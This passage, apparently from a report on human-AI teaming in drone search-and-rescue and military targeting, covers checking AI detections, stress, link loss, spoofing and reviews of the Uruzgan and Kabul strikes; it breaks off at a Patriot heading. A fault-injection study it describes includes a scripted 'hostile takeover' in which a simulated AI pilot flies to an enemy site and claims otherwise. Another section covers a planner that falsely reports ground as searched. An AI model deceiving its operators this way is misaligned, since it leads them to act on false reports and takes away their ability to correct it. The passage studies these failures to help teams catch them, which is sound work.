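Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University played a search-and-rescue game on a grid of rooms, corridors and fires, where they could see only nearby squares. They earned points for rescuing victims, whose health fell with every step the player took, and lost points for picking up decoys or dead victims. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes or 1,000 moves, two with a language model and one without. When a player pressed a key, the model gave directions in a chat window and the game showed the victims' health for five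 seconds.

With the model, players rescued significantly more victims per step and earned more points. The study did not measure time, so these results don't show that rescue was faster. Since the total number of victims saved did not rise significantly, the higher rate per step suggests that players took fewer steps, perhaps because they spent some of their time reading.

The sample is too small to show that the total was unchanged. Given its standard error, the estimate is compatible with anything from about 30% fewer victims saved to 55% more. The gain in efficiency is also hard to attribute to the model's advice. Players without the model never saw the victims' health, so showing the health figures alone might have helped just as much.

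The eye-tracking results are more relevant to checking. With the model, players looked less at the game and more at the chat window. If the paper's figures are shares of viewing time, the share spent on the game fell by about 18 percentage points for "novices" and about 7 for "experts". The experts also moved their eyes more. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that the experts kept checking the advice against the game, while the novices relied on it more passively.

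That reading is plausible, but players might look at the game simply to steer, not to check the advice. The researchers also never made the model give wrong advice on purpose, so nobody knows whether the experts would have caught more mistakes. Nor were they experts in rescue. The researchers sorted players by how well they tracked moving dots and picked out shapes in two tests beforehand, so the difference may reflect attention rather than experience, and a rescue team shouldn't assume that its veterans will check more.

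A practical precaution drawn from the study is to show the assistant's advice as a short recommendation on the map, next to the place it concerns. The operator could then read and check it at a glance, instead of looking away from the map to a separate chat window.

### When there isn't time for every check

Some searches don't leave enough time for the full procedure. If the weather is closing in, the analyst may have to choose which flags to open. Because the images overlap, one person can appear in several of them, which makes a partial check more useful. Suppose the detector has flagged all four images of the walker, so there are 44 flags in total, and the analyst opens them in random order at 30 seconds each.

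| Time for checking | Flags opened | Chance of seeing the walker at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 66% |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 92% |
| 22 minutes | 44 | 100% |

The analyst can probably do better than random order by first opening one flag per place, starting with the places where the walker is most likely to be. Stopping after ten minutes is then a reasonable risk if something urgent comes up, as long as somebody remains responsible for the unopened flags. Keeping those flags from piling up is a matter for the team's routine under stress.

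The leader faces a similar choice about whether to send the ground team before the drone has flown back to check a possible find. Suppose the find has a 30% chance of being the walker, the drone needs 12 minutes to fly back and look, and the ground team needs 40 minutes to walk there. If the leader waits for the drone and the find is the walker, help arrives 12 minutes later. If the team leaves at once and the find is something else, the team walks 12 minutes out and 12 minutes back for nothing. On average, waiting delays help to the walker by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 minutes, while leaving at once wastes 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 minutes of the team's time. Leaving at once is better if a minute of the walker's time matters at least five times as much as a minute of the team's. For an injured person in the cold it surely does, unless the route is dangerous or another find is more promising.

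The team can start acting on a detection while still checking it, because the team can turn back if the detection turns out to be wrong. This makes it reasonable to act even on a detection that is probably wrong.

### Decisions to use force

A strike can't be called back the way a search team can. A team sent to a detection that turns out to be a rock loses an hour, but a missile that hits the wrong vehicle kills the people in it. Doubt about a detection is therefore often a reason to send a search team, but a reason to wait before a strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

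Analysts get worse feedback after a strike than after a search. In a search for a missing walker, the ground team reports whether the walker was there, so the analyst learns which of the AI's flags were false. After a strike, often nobody can safely go and look, so a mistaken identification may stay in the records as a success.

The available figures on military detectors suggest that checking matters a lot. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Project Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has very likely improved since then. The figures also measure how often the software recognised a tank, but a commander needs to know how often a vehicle that the software calls a tank really is one. That depends on how many other vehicles are around, just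 as it depends on the number of empty images in the worked search.

According to the same report, one targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. The average time per target would fall from two minutes to 45 seconds. The approval rate alone can't show whether the software only reduced typing and searching through files, which would not weaken the check, or also reduced the time he spent looking at the evidence, which would.

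The same question arises about African Lion 2026, a US-led military exercise in Africa, where an approval process that used to take hours reportedly took three minutes. People may have spent much of the original time waiting for messages or for someone senior to be free, and cutting that wait does no harm. But if they used to spend ten minutes examining the evidence, a three-minute process removes at least seven minutes of that examination.

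Three minutes is enough to look at the raw image and an overlapping one, but probably not to fly back, watch a building for children, or find an officer who knows that a clinic moved there last week. Staff can do some of this work beforehand, such as keeping an up-to-date list of protected places. That helps with buildings but not with a person or car that arrived ten minutes ago. A drill is also a weak test of the risk, because nobody dies if the approval is wrong.

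The most serious allegations of hasty approval concern *Lavender*, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did this even though, according to the sources, a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

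The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

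Outsiders can't settle the matter from these statements, because the sources were anonymous and the military has not published records of how long the checks took. The two accounts could also both be partly true, since people may not always have carried out a required independent examination thoroughly during a busy week.

If the officers' description is right, though, the check could not have reliably caught the system's mistakes. The 10% is a share of the people the system had marked, so it is comparable with the 92% of false flags in the worked search, not with the 2%. It is a far better rate, but applied to 37,000 people it would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would catch only the women among them. A man who had the same name as a militant, or who had been given a militant's old phone, would pass every time. Doubling the check to 40 seconds would help him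 only if the officer used the time to look at something that could show he was the wrong man.

A commander who wants faster approvals should first list the mistakes that would make a strike wrong, then identify the check that would catch each one and how long it takes. If those checks need 15 minutes and the target will be gone in three, the team doesn't have time to approve the strike. Often the target will stay where it is, and the three-minute limit comes from the procedure.

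## Keeping the team working under stress and failure

A team can agree on its checks in advance and still skip them when people are tired, frightened or behind with their work. People often use "stress" to mean two things. *Task load* is how much work arrives in a given time. *Acute stress* is the body's short-term response to a threat, including a faster heartbeat and a rise in the hormone cortisol. Either can occur without the other, as when an image analyst with forty flags to open stays calm, or someone with nothing to do is terrified while waiting for news of a missing friend.

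### What fear, lack of sleep and overload change

Fear can narrow attention even when the task stays the same. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure* (1971), Weltman, Smith and Egstrom led participants to believe they were under the pressure of a 60-foot dive, although the pressure never rose. The participants did their main task as well as a comparison group but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision. A frightened drone operator might keep flying well but miss a warning in the corner of the screen.

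Most experiments on acute stress use milder threats, such as a speech in front of stern judges or a hand in icy water. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled results from these experiments in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* and found that stress lowered working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between tasks or rules by about 0.3. With the larger effect, the average stressed person would score below roughly 62% of unstressed people. That loss is modest, but it could be larger under a more frightening threat such as a rockfall. A team also needs to switch to another way of working when its equipment fails, so it should write down its fallback procedures rather than rely on inventing them.

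Lack of sleep affects some abilities more than others. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, found that sleep loss increased lapses of attention by almost 0.8 standard deviations but barely affected the accuracy of reasoning. A tired analyst may therefore judge a flag sensibly once they look at it but overlook the next one, so feeling clear-headed is not a good reason to stay at the screen.

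Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) found in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* that people under stress thought less about the team and more about their own task, and that this was associated with worse team performance. In a search, team members under stress may first stop giving updates that nobody has requested.

Other experiments increased people's task load without exposing them to any threat. The military aviators described earlier relied more on automation when their workload was higher, but people in the simulated tornado search responded to recommendations in much the same way with eight drones as with four. Higher load probably increases reliance mainly when it leaves too little time for checking.

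There is little direct evidence on how fear affects reliance on AI advice. A frightened person might rush to follow a loud alert or stick to their own plan. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) warns that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term while drawing attention away from the wider situation. Making every alert louder is therefore a poor way to reduce missed alerts.

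### Three alerts a minute

Suppose a drone sends its pictures live, and over rocky ground its detector raises three alerts a minute. An analyst who needs 30 seconds per alert can check two a minute. The queue grows by one alert a minute, so ten are waiting after ten minutes. Three alerts a minute is plausible, because one flight at Cergowa produced about two and a half hits a minute.

The table compares three remedies over an area that takes 30 minutes to fly at normal speed. It assumes that a stricter alert threshold halves the number of alerts and lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%.

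| Arrangement | Alerts | Waiting when the flight ends | Last alert checked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst, no change | 90 | 30 | 45 min | Alerts wait up to 15 minutes |
| Second analyst | 90 | 0 | 30 min | A trained person leaves another job |
| Stricter threshold | 45 | 0 | 30 min | More missed people |
| Flight at two-thirds speed | 90 | 0 | 45 min | 15 more minutes of flying |

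A second analyst gives the best result if the team has one. The two should split the ground between them, because teams in the drone-crew experiments by Porat's group often reported the same vehicle twice. In a team of five, the only person free to help may be the search leader, which would leave the search without a leader.

With the stricter threshold, the team would find a visible walker in 80% of searches instead of 90%. If it found nothing, the chance that the walker was still in the area would be 34% instead of 32%, using the assumptions of the previous section. The main drawback, which this small difference doesn't show, is that the team would miss some walkers it would have found with the old setting. The threshold also has to bring the rate well below two alerts a minute, because real alerts arrive in bursts and an analyst who is always busy can't catch up after a burst.

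Slowing the drone doesn't help the team find anyone sooner. At normal speed, an alert from minute 20 reaches the front of the analyst's queue at minute 30. At two-thirds speed, the drone doesn't reach that place until minute 30, so the analyst sees the picture at the same time. Slower flight does leave the drone closer for a second look, and a shorter queue may make the analyst less likely to rush, but the flight takes 50% longer and may require another battery.

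A backlog from a single flight is tolerable if the analyst starts with the most likely places and gets 15 uninterrupted minutes to finish. It becomes a serious problem when flights run back to back, because the analyst falls another 30 alerts behind every half hour. The search leader should then delay the next flight, find a second analyst or accept the stricter threshold.

The example also shows a weakness in the message plan, which warns the leader when a flag has waited ten minutes. Here that warning would first appear at minute 30, with 30 alerts already in the queue. A warning triggered by ten unopened alerts would appear after ten minutes, when the leader could still change the flight.

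### Faults that researchers injected on purpose

After the experiment with the synthetic pilot, Cooke's group ran another in which they deliberately broke parts of the system. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, summarise it alongside two earlier experiments. The navigator and photographer believed their pilot was an AI, but it was an experimenter following a script.

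Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no faults. Each later mission had one display fault and one AI fault, and the last also had a hostile takeover.

| Fault | What went wrong | How the team could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display | The aircraft's status disappeared | The pilot passed it on |
| Pilot's display | Altitude and airspeed disappeared | The photographer passed them on |
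| Pilot's display, more severe | Time, distance and bearing to the target disappeared too | The photographer and navigator filled the gaps |
| AI misunderstood completely | It kept asking the same question | A teammate sent the target information again |
| AI moved on too soon | It left before the photographer had a picture | A teammate ordered it back |
| AI misunderstood in part | It kept adjusting, for example, the altitude for the wrong target | A teammate repeated the correct information |
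| Hostile takeover | The AI flew to a known enemy site and claimed otherwise | A teammate contacted the intelligence staff |

Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, divided 19 of the teams into three groups by performance.

| Average | Weakest 7 teams | Middle 7 teams | Best 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults overcome per mission | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
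| Mission score | 275 | 303 | 381 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 829 | 898 | 904 |
| New kinds of message per mission | 36 | 22 | 46 |

Most missions had two faults, so the best teams overcame roughly nine in ten and the weakest little more than half. Teams were grouped partly by how many faults they overcame, so the first row shows the size of the gap but not its cause.

Teams did worse on the takeover than on the display and AI faults. With practice, they overcame more of the display faults but fewer of the AI faults. One likely reason is that a blank display is easy to recognise, whereas people have to infer an AI fault from odd behaviour. But every team met the faults in the same order, so the later AI faults may have been harder, or people may have been tired, as each session lasted seven hours.

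The better teams changed what they sent without sending more messages overall. The best teams volunteered about 1.2 pieces of information a minute in normal flight, 1.6 during display faults and 2.0 during AI faults. The weakest teams' rates were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, as if they treated both kinds of fault alike. Across all teams, the rate rose from normal flight by about 0.7 standard deviations during display faults and 0.8 during AI faults, which is a large response to extra task load.

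The best teams also asked more questions during AI faults, about 1.6 a minute compared with 0.8 in normal flight. Earlier research on all-human teams had suggested that good teams under pressure stop asking questions and rely on volunteered information. These teams seem to have asked questions to help work out what the AI was doing. But some of the increase was unavoidable, because when an AI repeats its question, someone has to repeat the answer.

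Lematta counted a message as new if it fell outside the photographing routine and its content, sender or recipient was new to the team. The middle teams sent the fewest new messages. They photographed targets about as efficiently as the best teams, but their overall scores were closer to those of the weakest. They may have perfected the routine and had little else to fall back on. The weakest teams also sent many new messages, so variety alone didn't help. Only the difference between the best and middle teams was significant, and only at the looser 10% threshold that Lematta chose because the sample was small.

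Two teams from the final mission illustrate this pattern. In one, all three members communicated more during every fault, and the team overcame them all, including the takeover. In the other, the members worked together to fix the display fault, but the navigator sent no messages during the AI fault, and the photographer did not react effectively to the takeover. Demir and colleagues conclude that flexible teams coped better, but their account of these two teams is inconsistent. They call the successful team's communication more rigid, although it scored lower than the other team on their measure of repeated patterns (48% versus 54%). The example is better evidence for staying in contact than for any ideal degree of flexibility.

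In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues describe resilient teams as ones that respond to sudden change quickly enough to keep the system effective. To test for resilience, a rescue team's exercises should include faults that leave every screen looking normal, as the AI faults did in their study.

### When the drone and the ground robot disagree

In those experiments the people could only talk to the pilot, but other systems let a person take the controls. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Effects of Autonomy Level and UAV Integration on Operator Decision-Making*, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied when people take over. Their 33 participants watched simulated videos of a ground robot carrying supplies while a drone flew ahead as an extra sensor. In one mode the robot sometimes asked the person to decide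 whether to take over, and in the other it drove without asking. The drone's information agreed with the robot's own sensors half the time and conflicted with them otherwise.

Being asked made people feel significantly more responsible without raising their mental workload. Conflicting information made them more likely to take over but did not significantly slow their decisions. They still valued the drone's view despite the frequent conflicts.

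A higher rate of takeovers isn't necessarily an improvement, because sometimes the robot is right. The participants watched videos, faced no danger and never had to regain control of a moving vehicle, so the result applies more to the decision to intervene than to the intervention itself. People who played video games reported lower workload, while frequent drivers and people with a good sense of direction took longer to decide and trusted their own judgement more. A team shouldn't assume its most confident member will be the quickest to take over.

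The most useful suggestion in Andersson and Othman's thesis is to show the operator the time difference between the drone's and the robot's reports, and to let the operator replay what the drone recorded. A drone flying ahead may photograph a clear road several minutes before the robot arrives, and a tree may fall across it in the meantime. Their reports then conflict even though neither machine is faulty. In a foot search, the ground team would see that the drone photographed a stream crossing 50 minutes ago, before the rain.

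*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications, concludes that teams of people and machines struggle to reorganise when something new happens, and show a rigidity that all-human teams may not. For the point about reorganising, the review cites a one-page 2018 conference paper by Cooke's group. It summarises that group's work fairly but adds no independent evidence on this point. The machine teammates in that work were a rule-based program or a person imitating one, so the finding may not hold for current language models.

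### Lost link

Pilots learn a fixed order of priorities for emergencies: aviate, navigate, communicate. They keep the aircraft under control, then work out where it is going, and then tell others. A drone team can do some of this simultaneously, because the analyst can use the radio while the operator handles the aircraft.

The first sign of a *lost link* is usually a signal warning or a frozen picture. A frozen picture of a hillside looks much like a live one, so the screen needs to show a running clock sent by the drone. The drone operator acts first, calling "lost link" with the time and last known position, then trying to restore the signal, for instance from higher ground. The search leader warns any helicopter crew nearby and keeps the ground team away from the landing place.

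When a drone loses its control link, it follows instructions that the operator set before take-off. Many small drones wait a few seconds, climb to a set height and fly straight back to the launch point. Operators can often choose hovering or landing instead. A straight return is dangerous if a ridge on the way is higher than the set height, and hovering wastes the battery if the link never comes back. In the United States, the Part 107 rules require the pilot to check the control link before flight and to ensure that the drone won't endanger people if control fails. Larger drones that share airspace with other aircraft can broadcast transponder code 7400, so that air traffic controllers know the pilot has lost the link and can expect the drone to follow its planned route.

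If the signal returns, the drone should not resume the search until the operator says so. If the drone lands safely, its memory card may hold photographs that never reached the analyst's screen. The map should show the ground in them as "photographed, not checked" until the detector and the analyst have checked them. If the drone doesn't return, the leader should treat any ground it covered after the last received image as unsearched.

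The war in Ukraine has shown how badly these arrangements can work when an enemy attacks the link. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) estimated that Ukrainian quadcopters survived about three flights on average in the early months, and that only about a third of drone missions succeeded. The next year, in a discussion of Russian electronic warfare in another RUSI report, *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds put Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month. The losses include drones that were shot down, so they don't measure jamming alone.

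Jammers often block satellite navigation along with the control signal, which leaves the drone without the position it needs to return automatically. A predictable flight home can also lead an enemy to the crew. From 2024, first Russian and then Ukrainian units increasingly controlled drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and both sides used onboard vision to follow targets after losing the signal. A mountain rescue team is far more likely to lose its link behind a ridge than to jamming, but like these units, it can plan each flight on the assumption that the link will fail.

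### False or missing position data

When satellite signals are missing, the operator normally gets a warning and may see the drone begin to drift. Sending the drone false signals, known as *spoofing*, is harder to spot because the screen still shows a position that looks valid. The first sign may be a jump on the map, or the camera showing forest where the map shows a lake.

The operator should stop any automatic route and fly by what the camera or an observer can see. Without satellite data, most small drones can still hold their height and stay level, and some can use downward-facing cameras to hold their position close to the ground. With false data, the lost-link procedure can make the fault worse, because the drone may carry out its automatic return correctly and still go to the wrong place. If the signal puts the drone 500 metres east of its true position, it will return to a point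 500 metres west of the launch point.

The error also spreads to everything that uses the drone's position. The detector may find the walker in a good photograph but attach the wrong coordinates. In the prototype that Merritt and colleagues describe, one software agent combines a map with the live positions of drones and rescuers and passes target coordinates to another agent that moves the drones. A false position could therefore send a second, working drone to the wrong valley.

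To return the work to people, the operator tells the analyst when the drone's position was last reliable. The analyst keeps every later flag but marks its location as uncertain, then tries to find it by matching a stream bend or path junction in the photograph to the map. Once the location is clear from the photograph, the search leader can send the ground team. The area marked on the shared map also needs correcting, because the drone may have photographed the wrong ground and left a gap that the map doesn't show.

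### An AI that stops

The AI may stop working without warning. In the example search, the first sign would be that the count of processed images stops rising while the drone is still taking pictures.

The analyst should announce the failure and say which image the software processed last. The drone operator can usually let the drone finish its planned photographs, because a detector on a laptop doesn't control the flight. This gives the team time to decide what to do next. If the AI also plans routes, the drone should finish the current leg, hold its position for a set time and then return home.

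Suppose the detector stops with 1,000 of the 2,000 images unprocessed. Viewing them all at 10 seconds each would take 2.8 hours. Because the images overlap, the analyst could look at every fourth one in about 42 minutes and still see the ground once. The leader might have the analyst do this for the most likely sectors while a colleague restarts the software to process the rest. The team should avoid having the analyst repair the laptop while nobody looks at the images.

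When a language-model system fails, other duties assigned to it can fail too. The prototype by Merritt and colleagues includes an agent that holds timed instructions, such as returning all drones to base at 18:00. If the agent stops at 17:50, somebody else needs to know about that instruction. A safe design would also store the latest return time in each drone, and the operator could write it on a card.

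When the software restarts, it should resume a few images before the last one it definitely processed. The analyst can then compare its new results on those images with the earlier ones before relying on it again.

### An AI that is confidently wrong

People notice a confident mistake only when it conflicts with another source, as in the hostile takeover, when the aircraft's behavior didn't match the pilot's messages. In a search, the planner might wrongly report that the team has already covered the stream valley because it confused two places with similar names in the radio log. The ground team could catch this because they remember walking past the valley, not through it.

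The person who sees the conflict should act first, whatever their role, by saying a short agreed phrase such as "mismatch, stream valley". Nobody should then act on that piece of advice until the search leader has settled the matter. People under stress are less likely to consider the team's whole picture, so they must be able to use the phrase without knowing who is right.

The drone will carry on with the wrong plan unless somebody stops it. Hard limits on battery and no-fly areas don't prevent this, because a plan can respect them all and still send the drone to the wrong valley. Merritt and colleagues add a preview, in which the operator approves each movement before the drones carry it out, and they argue for conservative defaults. In the worked search, a suitable default would be for the drone to hover if a request goes unanswered, then return home when its battery falls to a set level.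 Their position paper reports no measurements, so it can't show how many wrong plans an operator would catch. The preview helps most when it shows the information the plan is based on, which here is the supposed record of an earlier search.

The prototype stores a summary of each command and uses it as context for later ones, so a false summary could affect later plans even after the search leader rejects the current one. To return the work to people, the search leader should also correct the record, have someone review the decisions that used it, and plan the next flight by hand. The AI can resume that task after it has correctly answered a few questions about the search.

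Teams need to practise these procedures as well as their normal messages, as the training experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggested.

### Should the software take over when people are overloaded?

The procedures above all add work for people who may already have too much. *Adaptive automation* is meant to prevent this by changing the level of automation during the mission. It estimates how busy a person is from signs such as missed events, slow replies or heart rate, takes over a task when the estimate crosses a limit, and hands the task back later. Josten describes an assistance system for navy ships that switches between manual, assisted, semi-automated and automated modes according to the operator's estimated workload and intentions.

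Experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had people supervise simulated drones and ground robots while watching for changes on a map. Automatic target recognition switched on only for people who were missing too many changes. They noticed more changes and reported lower workload than people who had the same help all the time, and both groups did better than people without it. The software took over one clearly separate task, and participants didn't have to return suddenly to manual work in an emergency.

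Critics object that such systems change people's roles when they are under the most strain, so an overloaded analyst must also work out which tasks are still theirs. If the software then fails or reaches its limits, the analyst must take the work back when least able to do it. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99% of the time and then leap in. Igor Cherepinsky, an engineer who directed work on autonomous flight, described emergency handover to a person as a crutch for programmers whose AI has reached its limits.

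Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) that current designs let the automation take over the controls and leave people to watch for rare failures, a job they do badly. She would rather have people and machines share responsibility and depend on each other throughout.

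The objection is strongest against systems that infer a person's state. Suppose an analyst is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and a heart-rate monitor signals overload in 90% of those minutes and in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 minutes, it would give 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If each alarm triggered a role change, about two in three changes would be unnecessary. Heart rate is also an unreliable sign of overload because a frightened analyst may be keeping up with the work while a calm one falls behind.

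However, roles also change without adaptive automation. An overloaded analyst drops a task, often without telling anyone, and the team later discovers that nobody has opened the flags from the last flight. A role change that everyone has agreed on and can see is better. The number of unopened flags is a good trigger for such a change because it measures the work directly and everyone can check it.

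In the worked search, once ten flags are waiting, the software could begin grouping those that mark the same spot and sorting them by likely area. It would announce this in one line on the analyst's and the search leader's screens. It would stop sorting and grouping only after the queue had stayed below three for five minutes, since a single limit at ten could switch the sorting on and off every few seconds. The software would never reject a flag or send anyone out, so if it crashed, the analyst would lose only the grouping and sorting. The search leader would still decide on any larger change, such as a stricter threshold.

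## Investigating a mission that went wrong

When a search fails or a strike kills the wrong people, the team should find out why before memories fade or someone updates the software. Investigators who ask whose fault it was tend to stop at the last person who touched the controls. They should establish what each person could have known at each moment, and what would have had to be different for the mission to end better.

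### A method for the review

1. *Rebuild the timeline.* For each important moment, write down what the sensors showed, what the AI said, what each person knew and said, and who could have stopped or changed the action.
2. *Change one thing at a time.* Ask whether a different division of roles, message, level of trust or pace would have changed the outcome.
3. *Count the cost.* Ask what the same change would have done to missions that went well.
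4. *Trace the problem back.* Ask how the team came to work this way.

Suppose the walker in the example search spent a night outdoors because the team looked in the wrong place. An invented timeline could look like this:

| Time | Sensors and AI | People | Who could have changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | Drone photographs the walker by a stream, in four images | Drone operator is watching the battery | Nobody yet |
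| 13:35 | Detector has not processed the images | Ground team sees fresh boot prints at the footbridge but doesn't report them | Ground team |
| 13:44 | Detector flags all four images | Analyst opens one, takes the walker for a rock and rejects it | Analyst |
| 13:50 | Shared map shows three unopened flags | Analyst tells the leader "nothing in the valley" | Search leader, by checking the map |
| 13:55 | No change | Leader sends the ground team to the ridge | Search leader or ground team |

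A slower pace might not have helped. Opening the other three images would have taken 90 seconds, but they show the same person in the same light, so the analyst could have rejected them too. If the analyst had already seen thirty false flags that day, a reminder that the detector makes mistakes would have made things worse. A more accurate message, "one rejected, three unopened", would probably have made the leader wait, and a second person might then have recognised the walker. The boot prints were the best chance, because they didn't depend on anyone interpreting a photograph. But on a popular path, reporting every print would fill the radio with useless messages, so a reporting rule might cover only prints near the walker's last known position.

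The reviewer knows where the walker was, so the shape in the photograph looks obviously human, an effect called *hindsight bias*. To reduce it, the reviewer can give the image to five other analysts, mixed with images from ordinary searches, without telling them the outcome. If three of them also reject the image, replacing the original analyst won't solve the problem.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) provides a model for the last step. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, investigated two incidents in which air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft. Official boards had already examined the crews' actions, so a general asked him to explain how the Army got into a position where this could happen. His team read the boards' documents, interviewed people and watched crews train.

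Three military cases show what the method can and can't establish. This section uses Uruzgan and Kabul as evidence about human crews and the flow of information between them, not about AI advice. The third, Patriot, involved older automation and no drone crew.

### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The commander of a nearby special forces unit believed that the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank his troops.

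A Predator drone had been overhead for more than three hours. Its crew was in Nevada, while image analysts in Florida, whom the military called screeners, watched the same video. The analysts sent the crew chat messages, and the crew then spoke by radio to a soldier who directed aircraft for the ground commander. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published in Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning from the investigation file.

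| Time | Analysts in Florida | Drone crew in Nevada | What the crew told the ground unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | Possible weapon | Agreed | Possible rifle |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two | Doubted it and wanted a review | Two possible children |
| 05:41 | Not consulted | Thought they saw a scuffle | Potential human shields |
| 07:10 | Vehicles are leaving and are too far away to be outflanking anyone | Replied that it was too soon to tell | Nothing about this assessment |
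| About 07:20 | No new message | Unsure which way the vehicles were going | The road is trending back to the south, towards the troops |
| After 07:30 | Two possible children, later one adolescent | Guessed an age of about 12 | Early teens, later one adolescent |

The crew readily accepted reports of weapons but disputed reports of children. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

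Passing on the 07:10 assessment would have been the most promising change to a message. The soldier directing the aircraft considered an imminent threat sufficient grounds for the strike, and vehicles driving away are much less of a threat. But two minutes before the assessment, he had himself suggested that they might be avoiding contact. He later told investigators that the convoy could have prevented the attack by travelling north, so one more message might not have stopped it. The analysts also reported no women, although there were women in the vehicles, so even a crew that passed on every message would have given a partly false picture.

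A different division of roles might have helped more. The lead analyst had no direct contact with the ground unit and couldn't hear what the crew told it, so she didn't know they had left out her assessment. She could have corrected them if she had been able to listen to the radio and interrupt.

This arrangement raises a legal objection because she was a civilian contractor. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) describes a 2008 article in which an Air Force lawyer warned against civilians passing targeting information directly to pilots. One of the six enlisted analysts she supervised could have spoken instead. A second voice on the radio could also confuse a busy ground unit, so a sensible rule would be to interrupt only to correct something that affects the decision to fire.

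The command post in Kandahar could also have intervened. The officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and didn't wake his superiors. The ground commander had requested aircraft as a precaution, but others passed the request on as an emergency, and the helicopter crews set off believing troops were already in contact with the enemy. In Gregory's account, the officer who took over in the morning could see the vehicles moving away and went to fetch a military lawyer, without realising that a strike was imminent.

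There was time to wait, because at about 07:20 the vehicles were roughly 11 kilometres from the nearest troops and rarely drove faster than 16 kilometres an hour. They needed at least 40 minutes to arrive, and they then stopped for repairs for about half an hour. The ground commander had been willing to let them come closer, but a colonel who telephoned the command post at 08:20 created pressure to act sooner. The officer who took the call understood him to want a strike.

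According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. A closer look before the attack might have revealed the same thing, but a low pass would have alerted the people below and, if they had been insurgents, exposed the helicopters to fire.

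### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war. A strike cell in Qatar had mistaken the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi for a threat and followed his car around the city, as described in Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

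Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war.

The errors occurred over eight hours of surveillance, according to The Intercept (2021). Watching for longer doesn't correct a mistaken belief if people interpret each new event in light of that belief. An aid worker and a bomber could both drive between several buildings and load things into a car. Somebody had to ask how likely each observation would be if the driver were innocent.

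One change of roles would be to assign one person solely to that job and to looking for civilians. CBS News reported that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed at the time. A dedicated lookout might have seen the child, and two minutes is long enough to say "stop" if the lookout can speak directly to whoever is about to fire.

Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that the strike team had to review in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Anyone who already knows about the child will spot the child more easily. A fairer test would be to show the video, among clips of other compounds, to analysts who don't know about the child and count how many report a child in time. If few do, a lookout would be a weak safeguard, and the team would need to wait for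 a clearer view or call off the strike.

Outsiders can't test the messages in the same way because the full report is classified, and the public findings refer to communication breakdowns without setting out who told whom what. The Kabul case therefore supports the general warning about confirmation bias, but it is much less useful than Uruzgan for choosing a particular fix.

### Patriot, 2003

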